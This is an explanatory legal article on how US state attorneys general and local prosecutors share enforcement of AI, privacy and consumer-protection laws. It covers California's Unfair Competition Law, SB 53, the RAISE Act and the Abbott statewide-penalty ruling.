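# Enforcement of AI laws by many state and local prosecutors

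## What does it mean for many prosecutors to share one law?

In the United States, much of the law that applies to companies selling artificial intelligence is state law, and state and local government lawyers enforce it. Every state has an attorney general (AG), its chief law officer, who can sue a company on the public's behalf. A few states also let district attorneys, city attorneys or county counsel bring the same kind of suit under the same statute. Concurrent enforcement means that several public offices may each enforce one law. Under exclusive enforcement, the legislature assigns that power to a single office.

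Nearly all of these cases are civil, though the word "prosecutor" can suggest otherwise. In a civil case, the government asks a judge to order the company to change what it does and, usually, to pay, but nobody goes to prison. These cases are called public enforcement, to distinguish them from lawsuits that injured customers bring for themselves.

### The offices

The National Association of Attorneys General counts 56 AGs: one for each state, one for the District of Columbia and five for the territories. Voters elect the AG in 43 states. The governor appoints the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses by secret ballot in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. An AG represents the state and its residents as a body. The association's *Consumer Protection 101* makes explicit that even an AG who wins refunds for thousands of customers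 is not their lawyer. Consumer protection is only one part of the office's work, alongside defending the state in court and advising its agencies, and its staff can be small. *Consumer Protection* (Stempson, 2018), a chapter of the association's handbook, put the range at two people to 45.

The local offices are more varied. In most states, the voters of a county or judicial district elect a district attorney, who mainly prosecutes crimes. A city attorney is the lawyer for a city government. Voters elect the city attorney in Los Angeles and San Francisco, but in many other cities the council or city manager appoints one. County counsel does the same civil work for a county, and in California the county's board of supervisors normally appoints the county counsel. Local prosecutors work inside the AG's office only in Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island. Elsewhere they answer mostly to their own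 voters or to whoever hired them, so an AG and a local prosecutor can disagree about whether to sue a company at all.

Some states add a specialist agency. In California, the governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders appoint the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which makes rules under the state's general privacy law and enforces them through its own administrative proceedings. Utah gives public enforcement of its main consumer statute to a division of its commerce department, and Hawaii splits the work between the attorney general and a consumer agency. But Cox, Widman and Totten (2018), in *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*, found that in the vast majority of states only the attorney general can bring a public case under the general consumer protection statute, and that only a few such statutes give power to cities, counties or district attorneys.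 California's statute is one of the few and authorizes many offices. Several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in the state.

### Horizontal and vertical sharing

Two quite different situations go by the name of shared enforcement.

In horizontal sharing, fifty states apply similar laws to one national company. The company's chatbot is the same in every state, but each AG sues under a separate statute. Each state's courts have the last word on what their own statute means, so no higher court can make the fifty interpretations agree. A settlement with Ohio also doesn't, by itself, stop Oregon from suing over the same conduct. AGs often deal with this by pooling their cases in a multistate action, a practice that the National Association of Attorneys General traces to a late-1970s settlement with General Motors.

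In vertical sharing, state and local offices apply the same law of the same state. There is one text, and one supreme court can eventually settle what it means. The offices can still differ over which companies to investigate, which legal theory to try first and how much to accept in settlement. (Legal scholars, Cox and colleagues among them, often keep "vertical" for the division between federal and state government. Here it means the division between a state and its own cities and counties.)

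A company that sells throughout the country may face an attorney general in each state and several local prosecutors' offices in California, all at the same time.

### Laws against unfair and deceptive practices

The most important statutes here ban unfair or deceptive acts and practices (UDAP laws). They cover consumer goods and services in general, so an attorney general does not need an AI-specific statute to sue an AI company that misleads its customers.

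Before the 1960s, cheated customers had few legal options. To win a fraud case under judge-made law, a customer had to prove that the seller had made a false statement of fact and intended to deceive, and that the customer had justifiably relied on the statement. An Illinois court rejected a fraud claim over a dance studio's false praise of a customer's talent because it considered the praise only opinion. Pridgen (2015), in *Wrecking Ball Disguised as Law Reform*, cites the case in a history and defense of state consumer protection laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a national agency founded in 1914, had held power over unfair or deceptive practices since 1938. But it was one agency for the whole country, and by the late 1960s critics were attacking it as weak and inefficient. Customers could not sue under its statute themselves. When a federal appeals court confirmed this in 1973,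 one of its concerns was that private suits would produce "piecemeal" rulings. People now make a similar complaint about public enforcers.

The FTC responded by recruiting the states. Its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, told Congress in 1967 that state laws would bring "quicker and more precise action" on local matters, according to Chopra and Frotman's *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool*. A 1966 model law listed eleven deceptive practices but proved more useful to business rivals than to consumers. Most states followed a 1967 model from the FTC and the Council of State Governments, which was revised in 1970. Under that model, legislatures could copy the FTC's whole ban, copy it without the word "unfair", or list thirteen forbidden practices and add a catch-all. Only Kansas, Ohio and Utah adopted a third model, from 1971. By 1981 every state had a consumer protection act of some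 kind. These laws are similar but not identical because legislatures picked from different models.

The FTC's definitions are still the usual starting point, since most of the state statutes direct courts to take guidance from its decisions. Its current summary (Federal Trade Commission, 2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means, roughly, important enough to affect what the consumer does. A company that advertises its software as free of bias, when its own tests have found otherwise, would clearly risk being found deceptive under this definition.

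A practice can be unfair even if the seller makes no false statement. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission (1980) set out this test in a letter to two senators and gave the example of sellers who took apart a home furnace for "inspection" and refused to put it back together until the owner signed a contract. In a harder case from the letter, a seller leaves out complex technical data. This may make it more difficult for buyers to choose but may also allow the seller to charge less, so the FTC has to weigh one effect against the other. Congress deliberately kept the law's wording general because the legislators of 1914 thought that defining every unfair practice would be "an endless task" and that any finished list would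 leave loopholes.

States have kept their own variations. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, found that 45 states and the District of Columbia had broad bans on deception that both consumers and a state agency could enforce. Comparable bans on unfair or unconscionable conduct existed in 39 states and the District. Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming then required the state to prove that the company acted knowingly or intentionally. Some of these findings are now out of date. New York's statute covered only deceptive practices for nearly fifty years, but it was extended to "unfair" and "abusive" ones from February 17, 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The legislature gave the new powers to the AG and not to private plaintiffs, according to *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2025) on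 the legal blog Inside Class Actions.

### How a case proceeds

Suppose an AI photo app promises to delete customers' pictures on request, and a newspaper reports that it keeps them. Some customers have already complained to the AG. Many offices try to mediate individual complaints, and similar complaints about one company are a common reason to look further. The office cannot pursue everything. Stempson lists factors that offices may weigh when choosing cases: how many consumers the practice affects and how badly, whether they are especially vulnerable, how the case would affect the law, and whether publicity would help educate people. The AG's own priorities also count.

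Outsiders can't inspect the photo app's servers, so the next step is usually a civil investigative demand (CID), an order that lets the office obtain documents or testimony before filing a lawsuit. A private plaintiff generally gets this kind of access only after suing. The FTC can also use CIDs to demand physical objects and written answers, and many AGs can require written answers and sworn statements. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a 2026 law school course, describes these as powerful tools that most civil litigants lack. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, the investigation has often been under way for a long time before the company receives a CID.

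A CID can be very broad, and the two sides tend to negotiate over it. The company's lawyers might offer one year of deletion logs instead of five, or ask for limits on who may see its source code. These "meet and confer" talks are routine enough that a conference of attorneys general in spring 2026 held a panel on them, with speakers from both sides, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *2026 NAAG Spring Consumer Protection Conference* (2026).

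If the evidence is thin, the office may drop the matter. If it is strong, settlement talks usually follow, and a settlement can take two forms. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company promises to change its conduct and the state files no complaint, although many states require the parties to file the assurance in court. In a consent judgment, the state files a complaint and the settlement becomes a court order, often on the same day. If the company breaks an assurance, that typically counts as initial evidence that it violated the consumer law, but the state must still win its case. A company that violates a consent judgment can be held in contempt of court.

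If the two sides don't settle, the office sues and has to prove its case to a judge or jury. Most state enforcers cannot impose penalties on their own, though a minority can order a company to stop a practice.

Cox and colleagues sort the possible remedies by purpose. Injunctive relief governs future conduct, for example by requiring the photo app to delete the pictures and let an outside auditor check. Public compensation goes to the people harmed, as refunds or in another form such as canceling a contract. Government money is everything the company pays that does not compensate consumers, including the state's legal costs and civil penalties. Legislatures usually set civil penalties per violation, and in Carter's survey most states' figures lay between $1,000 and $50,000. The total therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a court treated each of 10,000 customers as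 one violation, the same conduct could cost up to $10 million in a state at the bottom of that range and $500 million in a state at the top.

### Technical obligations

Many consumer cases depend on facts that a layperson can check. If an app advertises a free trial but charges on the first day, the advertisement and a bank statement prove most of the case. But AI laws increasingly contain technical obligations, which are legal duties whose breach an enforcer can show only by examining how a system was built, how it was tested or how it behaves.

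A law might require companies to label AI-generated images with a hidden marker that software can read. To check compliance, an enforcer has to generate many images rather than look at one, run a detector over them, and perhaps repeat the test after cropping or compressing the files. If the marker survives in 97 of 100 images, someone must decide whether the company has complied.

A duty to assess a hiring model for bias is harder still. A prosecutor can check documents to see whether the company did an assessment, but has to evaluate the method to decide whether it was any good. Suppose the model recommends 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent threshold that the 1978 federal employment guidelines adopted as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. But with samples this small, a gap at least that wide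 would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the model treated both groups alike. One examiner could reasonably call this a warning sign and another could call it noise. Unless the statute names a test, the office that brings the case is the first to choose one.

### The two claims

Supporters of concurrent enforcement claim that more enforcers catch more violations. Extra offices bring extra staff and money, and an office close to a community may notice a harmful practice before a distant one does. Chopra and Frotman make this argument for letting states enforce federal consumer finance law. They were then director and general counsel of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so they were defending a system they helped to run. Rachel Barkow, a legal scholar whose work Cox and colleagues discuss, makes a separate argument about independence. She reasons that federal agencies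 will tend to follow the president's priorities, and that adding state AGs makes it harder for powerful interests to stop enforcement.

Critics claim that many enforcers produce inconsistent or politicized standards. Even offices acting in good faith could be inconsistent, choosing different tests for the same hiring model and demanding different fixes. Critics who see politicization say that officials pick targets and legal theories for their own advantage. Business groups, above all the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, accuse AGs of seeking publicity, inventing theories of liability that no company could have foreseen, and piling onto the same defendant in what the institute calls "swarm litigation". Some academic critics raise milder worries that enforcement is unpredictable and that it becomes unclear who is accountable when several governments enforce one policy.

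Both sides developed these arguments mainly about federal and state enforcers and ordinary consumer or financial fraud. Applying them to city and county lawyers, or to duties like the bias assessment above, requires more evidence.

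## Who may enforce which AI and privacy laws?

Legislatures decide who may enforce each law separately, and their choices differ even within a single state. In California, only the AG can seek penalties under the state's frontier AI law from a developer that breaks its own published safety plan, but a city attorney can sue a company whose image generator omits a required hidden marker. The table lists eight laws as they stood in December 2026, starting with those that only state officials can enforce. A right to cure lets a company avoid a lawsuit by fixing the violation within a fixed time after the enforcer notifies it.

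| Law | Public enforcer | Civil penalty or fine | Right to cure | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | AG | Up to $1 million per violation | None | January 1, 2026 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | AG; licensing agencies can add sanctions later | $10,000–$12,000 if curable; $80,000–$200,000 if not; $2,000–$40,000 a day if it continues | 60 days | January 1, 2026 |
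| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | AG; Department of Financial Services for required filings | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | None | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | AG | Up to $20,000 per violation | 60 days, until 2030; not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations | January 1, 2027 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) | AG in court; CalPrivacy in its own proceedings | $2,500, or $7,500 if intentional or involving minors, before inflation adjustments | None guaranteed since 2023 | January 1, 2020 |
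| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | AG, city attorneys, county counsel | $5,000 per violation, with each day separate | None | August 2, 2026 |
| California AB 621 (sexual deepfakes) | AG, district attorneys, city attorneys, county counsel | Set per violation, higher for malice | No general right | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado Privacy Act | AG, district attorneys | Up to $20,000 per violation | General 60-day right ended January 1, 2025 | July 1, 2023 |

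In September 2026, California's legislature sent the governor more bills on employers, advertisers, online platforms and chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) summarizes them.

### Laws reserved to state officials

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover "frontier" models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. New York defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

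The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) penalizes a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about its risks or not following its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and the penalty requires a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General".

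New York's legislature first set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million for its version of the law, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the changes on March 27, 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets the AG sue but lacks the word "only", which California's law uses to limit suits to the AG. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to receive incident reports and enforce a separate duty to file ownership and contact details. The office must consider forwarding incident reports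 to the AG but can decide not to. Because the reports are also exempt from public records requests, the AG may depend on the office to learn of an incident.

In Texas, the AG has sole enforcement authority but must follow several steps before suing. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter that contains the Responsible AI Governance Act, lets the AG issue civil investigative demands in response to complaints that consumers submit through the AG's website. If the AG concludes that a company broke the law, the AG must give it written notice and 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies. The AG cannot sue over the violation if the company does all this. If the case reaches court, the judge starts by presuming that the company used reasonable care, and a company that found the violation through its own adversarial testing has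 a defense.

Several of the Texas bans also require intent. A hiring model that recommends 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women would not violate the discrimination ban on those numbers alone, because the statute requires an intent to discriminate and unequal results are not enough to prove it. If a court has found a violation and the AG recommends further sanctions, an agency that licenses the company can suspend the license or impose a penalty of up to $100,000. The act overrides every city and county rule on the use of AI systems.

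Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly requires companies to disclose information. A company must give notice when an automated system will materially influence a decision about, for example, a job, a lease or a loan. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer ways to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to get a human review. An enforcer can check most of this from documents, but a record that someone approved the result is weak evidence that the reviewer did not "default to the system output", as the law requires. Legislators gave the AG's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee.

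The penalty of up to $20,000 reported by the National Law Review comes from Colorado's general consumer protection act. District attorneys can also enforce that act, and SB 26-189 makes every violation a deceptive trade practice under it. They could therefore have enforced the AI law too, but the legislature provided that the AG enforces these duties "exclusively", regardless of the rest of the consumer code. When the law will take effect in practice is less certain than its official start date. The Colorado Attorney General took comments on draft rules until October 26, 2026, with final rules due by January 1, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Before the legislature rewrote the law, the developer xAI challenged the 2024 version in federal court, and a judge paused its enforcement in April 2026, according to Proskauer's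 *What Colorado AI Law’s Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

### Laws open to local offices

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2025), the amended form of SB 942, requires large providers of generative AI to embed information about a file's origin in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer the public a free tool that reads that information. The attorney general, any city attorney or any county counsel can sue. Because each day counts as a separate violation, a provider that went 100 days without the tool could owe $500,000.

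An amendment, AB 853, moved the law's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes another bill, SB 1000, that was pending when the law took effect and would extend it to smaller providers and replace the detection tool with a different kind of verification tool. This is awkward for enforcers, who gained the power to penalize companies for missing a technical standard while it was under revision.

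California's AB 621, a 2025 law, covers deepfakes that show real people in sexually explicit images or videos without their consent. Victims could already sue. The law lets public lawyers at all levels sue too, and it covers businesses that knowingly keep a deepfake site of this kind running, for example by hosting it or processing its payments. The San Francisco city attorney, who had sued several "nudify" websites in 2024, sponsored the bill.

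The Colorado Privacy Act, which both the AG and district attorneys enforce, lets residents opt out of automated profiling that feeds into significant decisions, including decisions on housing and credit. From 2027, only the AG will be able to penalize a large rental platform for scoring prospective tenants by algorithm without notice, but a district attorney could sue the platform for ignoring an applicant's valid opt-out.

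### The two enforcers of the CCPA

California's general privacy law came to regulate AI largely through CalPrivacy's rules. These require many businesses to assess privacy risks and, from January 1, 2027, to notify people and let them opt out when automated systems make significant decisions about them. Consumers can sue under the law only over certain data breaches.

The AG and CalPrivacy enforce the same duties by different means. The AG sues in court and can seek civil penalties and an injunction. CalPrivacy investigates, decides whether there is probable cause, holds an administrative hearing and can then order the business to stop the violation and pay a fine. The maximum amounts are the same for civil penalties and fines.

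The act also has rules to stop the two from punishing the same violation twice. If the AG asks, CalPrivacy must suspend its investigation or proceeding and let the AG take over. CalPrivacy has no such power over the AG. But once CalPrivacy issues a decision or order against a business, the AG cannot file a civil action against that business for the same violation. None of these rules mentions district attorneys or city attorneys.

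### Older laws and the 2025 advisory

A company that complies with every AI statute in the table can still be sued over its AI product under older, general laws. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (January 2025) explains how the state Attorney General's Office interprets those laws, without creating new duties.

Much of the advisory concerns California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's main UDAP law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The advisory's examples of likely deception include advertising a service as fully automated when people do part of the work, and claiming without basis that a system is more accurate than a human or free from bias. Its standard for unfairness is broader than the FTC's three-part test. A use of AI may be unfair if its harm outweighs its usefulness, or if it offends public policy or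 is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". Two offices could disagree in good faith about how those words apply to a chatbot.

The advisory also covers other fields. A vendor that screens job applicants for employers can be directly liable for discrimination. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if a model made the decision. The CCPA can cover what an AI system infers about a person as well as what the person discloses. Pricing software may violate competition law even if nobody meant it to. A company that supplies an AI product may also be liable if it knew, or should have known, that customers would use the product to break the law. This last point, which the advisory covers in a single sentence, is perhaps its most far-reaching for developers of general-purpose models.

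General consumer law in other states exempts some industries. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 states exempt insurance companies from their UDAP laws, 14 exempt utilities and seven exempt most lenders. A state's UDAP law may therefore not cover an insurer's pricing algorithm even though it covers an identical algorithm used by a retailer.

### Can a local prosecutor enforce an AG-only law through the UCL?

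The UCL bans "unlawful" practices, and according to the California Attorney General's Office, a violation of any other state, federal or local law is "independently actionable" under it. An enforcer who proves that a business broke another law can therefore seek the UCL's remedies, which include an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The Attorney General, every district attorney and the lawyers for some cities and counties can bring such a case. The California Supreme Court's 2020 *Abbott* ruling lets a district attorney seek penalties for violations across the state.

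Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reported that local district attorneys could bring cases under the AI Transparency Act. The act's enforcement clause names city attorneys and county counsel, not district attorneys. But it doesn't confine enforcement to the officials it names, so a district attorney could probably borrow a violation of the act as the basis for a UCL claim.

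It is harder to say who may enforce SB 53. For example, a developer might fail to report a serious incident, the attorney general might do nothing, and a district attorney might then sue over the missing report under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

The district attorney would first argue from the wording of SB 53, which reserves to the AG "a civil penalty described in this section". UCL penalties and injunctions come from a different section. The UCL's remedies are also cumulative to those of other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. The California Supreme Court has allowed UCL claims based on statutes that the plaintiffs could not sue under directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), it let a private group sue over cigarette sales to minors, although the criminal statute gave private parties no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013),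 it let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law after Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law. The court reasoned in both cases that a UCL plaintiff enforces the UCL and not the underlying statute.

The developer would answer that the legislature chose the word "only" deliberately. Lawmakers named city attorneys and county counsel in the AI Transparency Act, which is next to SB 53 in the same code, but left them out of SB 53. Courts also tend to prefer a specific, recent statute to a general, older one. The developer could cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the same court held that plaintiffs may not use the UCL to "plead around" an absolute bar to relief. It could also cite *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), which confirmed that private plaintiffs can't base a UCL claim on the state's insurance practices statute alone, because the court had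 earlier held that they have no right to sue under it.

No published California decision appears to settle this question for a clause like SB 53's, which has been in force for less than a year. The precedents on both sides mainly concern private plaintiffs. The closest case involving a local prosecutor is *Solus Industrial Innovations v. Superior Court* (2018). After an explosion killed two workers, the Orange County district attorney sought UCL penalties for workplace safety violations, although a state agency enforces those rules. The court let the claim proceed, but the dispute was about whether federal law preempted it, not which state or local office could sue.

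The district attorney has the better argument on the text alone, because "only" still has the effect of reserving the million-dollar penalty for the AG. A judge who gave more weight to the legislature's apparent wish for a single enforcer could reasonably disagree. The penalty might be small, because one unfiled report could count as a single $2,500 violation. An injunction that dictated how a developer reports incidents would matter more.

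The CCPA raises a different problem because it expressly limits borrowing. Nothing in it may serve as the basis for a "private right of action under any other law", and federal trial courts have dismissed consumers' UCL claims for that reason. A district attorney would argue that "private" doesn't naturally describe a case that a government office brings for the public. A company could respond that the act sets rules for whether the AG or CalPrivacy goes first, and that a district attorney who isn't bound by those rules would disrupt them. The wording again favors the prosecutor, but the company's objection is stronger here than under SB 53, which has only one enforcer to protect from interference.

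### When a safety promise becomes a deceptive statement

AI companies make many safety promises that no statute requires. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* that President Trump called one set, which AI executives agreed to at the White House, "morally binding". An attorney general can't sue a company over a moral obligation but can sue it for telling customers that it keeps a promise when it doesn't.

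The ordinary test for deceptive practices applies to such claims. Suppose a company's website states that outside experts test every new model before release, but the company releases one without any outside test. The investigators use a civil investigative demand to get the testing records and compare them with the website. They only have to show that the tests never took place, and don't have to judge whether the model is dangerous.

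The FTC has brought cases like this for decades, mostly over privacy policies. Everalbum, a photo app company, had told users it would delete their photos when they deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

Materiality is likely to be the most disputed issue in a case about safety claims. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not care whether experts tested it for help with biological weapons, but a parent may care a great deal whether anyone tested its replies to suicidal teenagers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, which helps the enforcer. A pledge made to government officials is weaker evidence of consumer deception than the same pledge on a product page.

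The wording of a promise also affects how easily it can be enforced. "We test every model" is a statement of fact and can be false when the company publishes it. "We will test every model" is a prediction, so the enforcer generally has to show that the company never intended to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be true or false. A careful lawyer will steer a company toward the vague version, and a company can always withdraw a specific promise. Deception law on its own therefore sets no minimum level of safety, and it may discourage the specific promises that would be most useful to the public.

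SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly correct this. A large developer must have a framework, and New York lists ten topics the framework must cover in detail. A developer that fails to follow its framework violates the law, whether or not any customer was misled. The developer can still weaken its framework, but in New York it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Both acts separately ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed that exception among the amendments that narrowed SB 53. The exception may protect developers less than they expect, because a district attorney who thinks a developer lied about its safety tests can sue under the UCL without relying on a violation of SB 53. A misleading statement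 to customers already violates the UCL, which doesn't require proof of bad faith. The developer could argue that SB 53 permits good-faith mistakes, but *Cel-Tech* distinguishes between conduct that a statute clearly permits and conduct that it merely leaves unpunished, and SB 53's exception reads more like the second.

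## How can one California county prosecutor sue for the whole state?

A district attorney normally has power only within their own county. The Napa County district attorney, for example, cannot charge someone with a burglary in San Diego. But when that district attorney sues a company under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the plaintiff is the People of the State of California, and the judge can award penalties for violations in all 58 counties. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in 2020, over the objections of the attorney general and the state's district attorneys association.

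### The offices that can sue

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* lists who may bring a UCL case. Sixty-six offices can sue without anyone else's consent: the attorney general, every district attorney, the city attorney of any city with more than 750,000 people (Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose), the county counsel of any county that contains such a city, and the city attorney of San Francisco, which is both a city and a county. Other county counsel can sue over violations of a county ordinance if the district attorney agrees, and a city's full-time prosecutor can sue with the district attorney's consent.

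Justice Goodwin Liu traced how the list of officials who can sue grew in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the decision that settled the question of statewide penalties. The original 1933 law let courts order only injunctions. In 1972 the legislature gave the attorney general and district attorneys the power to seek civil penalties. It gave the same power to big-city attorneys in 1974, San Jose's city attorney in 1988, county counsel in 1991 and city prosecutors in 1992. Legislators passed the 1974 bill although opponents warned of "harmful competition" between cities and counties. They also passed the later bills, most of which the California District Attorneys Association opposed, arguing that its members and the attorney general had the "training and experience" for this work.

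Until 2004, almost anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public, including a lawyer with no injured client. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property. It didn't change public enforcement, so a prosecutor can still sue over an illegal practice that cost nobody money. This matters for AI products because users may lose no money when a chatbot company misleads them about what happens to their conversations.

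### What a case is worth, and to whom

The UCL caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation and sets no minimum. The judge must impose some penalty for each violation and must weigh the relevant circumstances the parties raise. These include how serious the misconduct was, how many violations the company committed, how long and how persistently the misconduct continued, and whether it was willful. The judge also considers the company's assets, liabilities and net worth, so the same conduct can cost a large developer more than a startup. A company that intentionally violates an injunction faces a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing conduct is a separate violation.

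The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales under California's false advertising law, the state supreme court counted one violation for each customer deceived, however many false statements the salesman had made. By that count, a company that deceives 10,000 customers commits 10,000 violations, and the maximum penalty is $25 million. California's *Senate Bill No. 461* (2021) contains the current rules on who receives the money.

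| Who brings the case | Who receives a $25 million penalty |
|---|---|
| Attorney general | $12.5 million to the county where the court entered judgment, $12.5 million to the state |
| District attorney or county counsel | $25 million to the county where the court entered judgment |
| City attorney of Los Angeles or San Jose | $12.5 million to the city, $12.5 million to the county |
| City attorney of San Diego | $25 million to the city |
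| City attorney of San Francisco | $25 million to the combined city and county |

Suppose that only 300 of the 10,000 customers live in the district attorney's county. If the district attorney could seek penalties for those 300 alone, the county could receive at most $750,000. Statewide authority raises that maximum to $25 million, and the counties where the other 9,700 customers live get none of it.

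If the company offers $3 million to end the case quickly, that is 12 percent of the ceiling and might be a poor bargain for the state, but it is four times the most the county could have won for its own residents. The district attorney is therefore tempted to accept, and holding out for more risks letting another county settle first. But statewide recovery may also make the case affordable for a small office, which might never sue a national company if it could recover only for a few hundred local customers.

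The statute reserves the penalty money for enforcing consumer protection laws, so local offices can't spend it on roads or parks. This limits what the county can gain, but it may do little to weaken the incentive for the office that brings the case, which can use the money to pay its own consumer lawyers. A county board could also respond to a large penalty by cutting the office's ordinary budget, which would in effect free up some money for roads and parks.

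### The Abbott case

In 2016 Tony Rackauckas, then the Orange County district attorney, sued Abbott Laboratories, Teva and several related drug companies over Niaspan, a prescription drug for high cholesterol. He alleged that the companies had agreed to delay a cheaper generic version, causing patients, insurers and public health programs to overpay. He sought an injunction, restitution (money returned to those who overpaid) and civil penalties.

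The companies asked the trial court to strike 16 references to "California" from the complaint, which would have limited the money at stake to one county. They said they wanted to "focus" the case and any settlement talks. The trial court refused because it considered their worries premature. A divided Court of Appeal sided with the companies in 2018, but the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2020.

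The companies conceded that a district attorney could obtain a statewide injunction, so the dispute was only about whether one could also recover money statewide, which the UCL doesn't address. Liu, who wrote for the court, relied on the statute's other wording. Courts must impose a penalty for "each violation" and may restore money to "any person in interest", with no mention of geography. Even when the attorney general sues, half the penalty goes to the county of judgment wherever the victims live, which suggested to Liu that legislators weren't trying to tie the money to where the harm occurred. The section on violated injunctions distinguishes the county where a violation occurs from the county where a court issued the injunction, so legislators evidently knew how to write a geographic limit but hadn't written one for penalties.

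This is a reasonable reading, though not the only one. Liu acknowledged that the legislative record contains no specific sign of what the legislature intended. The Court of Appeal had started from a different presumption, that a district attorney has only the civil powers the legislature specifically grants, and had found no grant of statewide power. Liu answered that the UCL expressly lets district attorneys sue, and that the older case behind the presumption was about whether a prosecutor could join a lawsuit at all, not how much a prosecutor could ask for.

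The practical objections were probably more troubling than the textual ones, because they came from other prosecutors. The attorney general filed a brief supporting the drug companies' position, arguing that local prosecutors would compete to settle first and collect penalties for their own counties, at the expense of victims elsewhere who cannot vote them out. The attorney general also worried that a county acting alone could weaken California's position in national and international cases. The brief also expected harm to the cooperation between state and local offices, which had relied for decades on a shared understanding that local authority had geographic limits.

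The District Attorneys Association echoed these concerns, although its own members would gain power from a ruling for Orange County. The association warned in its brief that a district attorney who misused power over consumers elsewhere would face "no democratic safeguards", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2020). Several city attorneys, Santa Clara's county counsel and the statewide associations of cities and counties sided with Orange County. After the ruling, the San Francisco City Attorney (2020), who had led that group, called local prosecutors a "force multiplier" for consumer rights.

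Liu wrote that the court did not take the objections lightly, then answered most of them. Restitution goes to victims, so only penalties could tempt a county to race. A settlement that undervalues statewide claims may be better than no case, and the attorney general's limited resources were a significant reason the legislature kept adding offices. The spending rule limits any windfall, and the attorney general can step into a case that is going badly. Liu wrote that, in any event, the choice between centralized and decentralized enforcement belonged to the legislature.

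Liu also noted that the attorney general had offered only one example of a county acting alone. The district attorney of Trinity County, which has about 16,000 people in the mountains of northern California, sued Volkswagen soon after the discovery that the company had rigged diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The district attorney used contingency-fee counsel, private lawyers who take a share of whatever the case recovers. The attorney general was already investigating the same conduct, in what became litigation involving all 50 states. The Trinity district attorney eventually dropped the suit, with no apparent harm to the larger case.

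Before 2020, a district attorney who sought statewide penalties risked having a court strike the claim, as the Court of Appeal did in this case. The lack of other examples, which Liu took as a sign that the fears were abstract, is therefore weak evidence about what would happen once that risk was gone.

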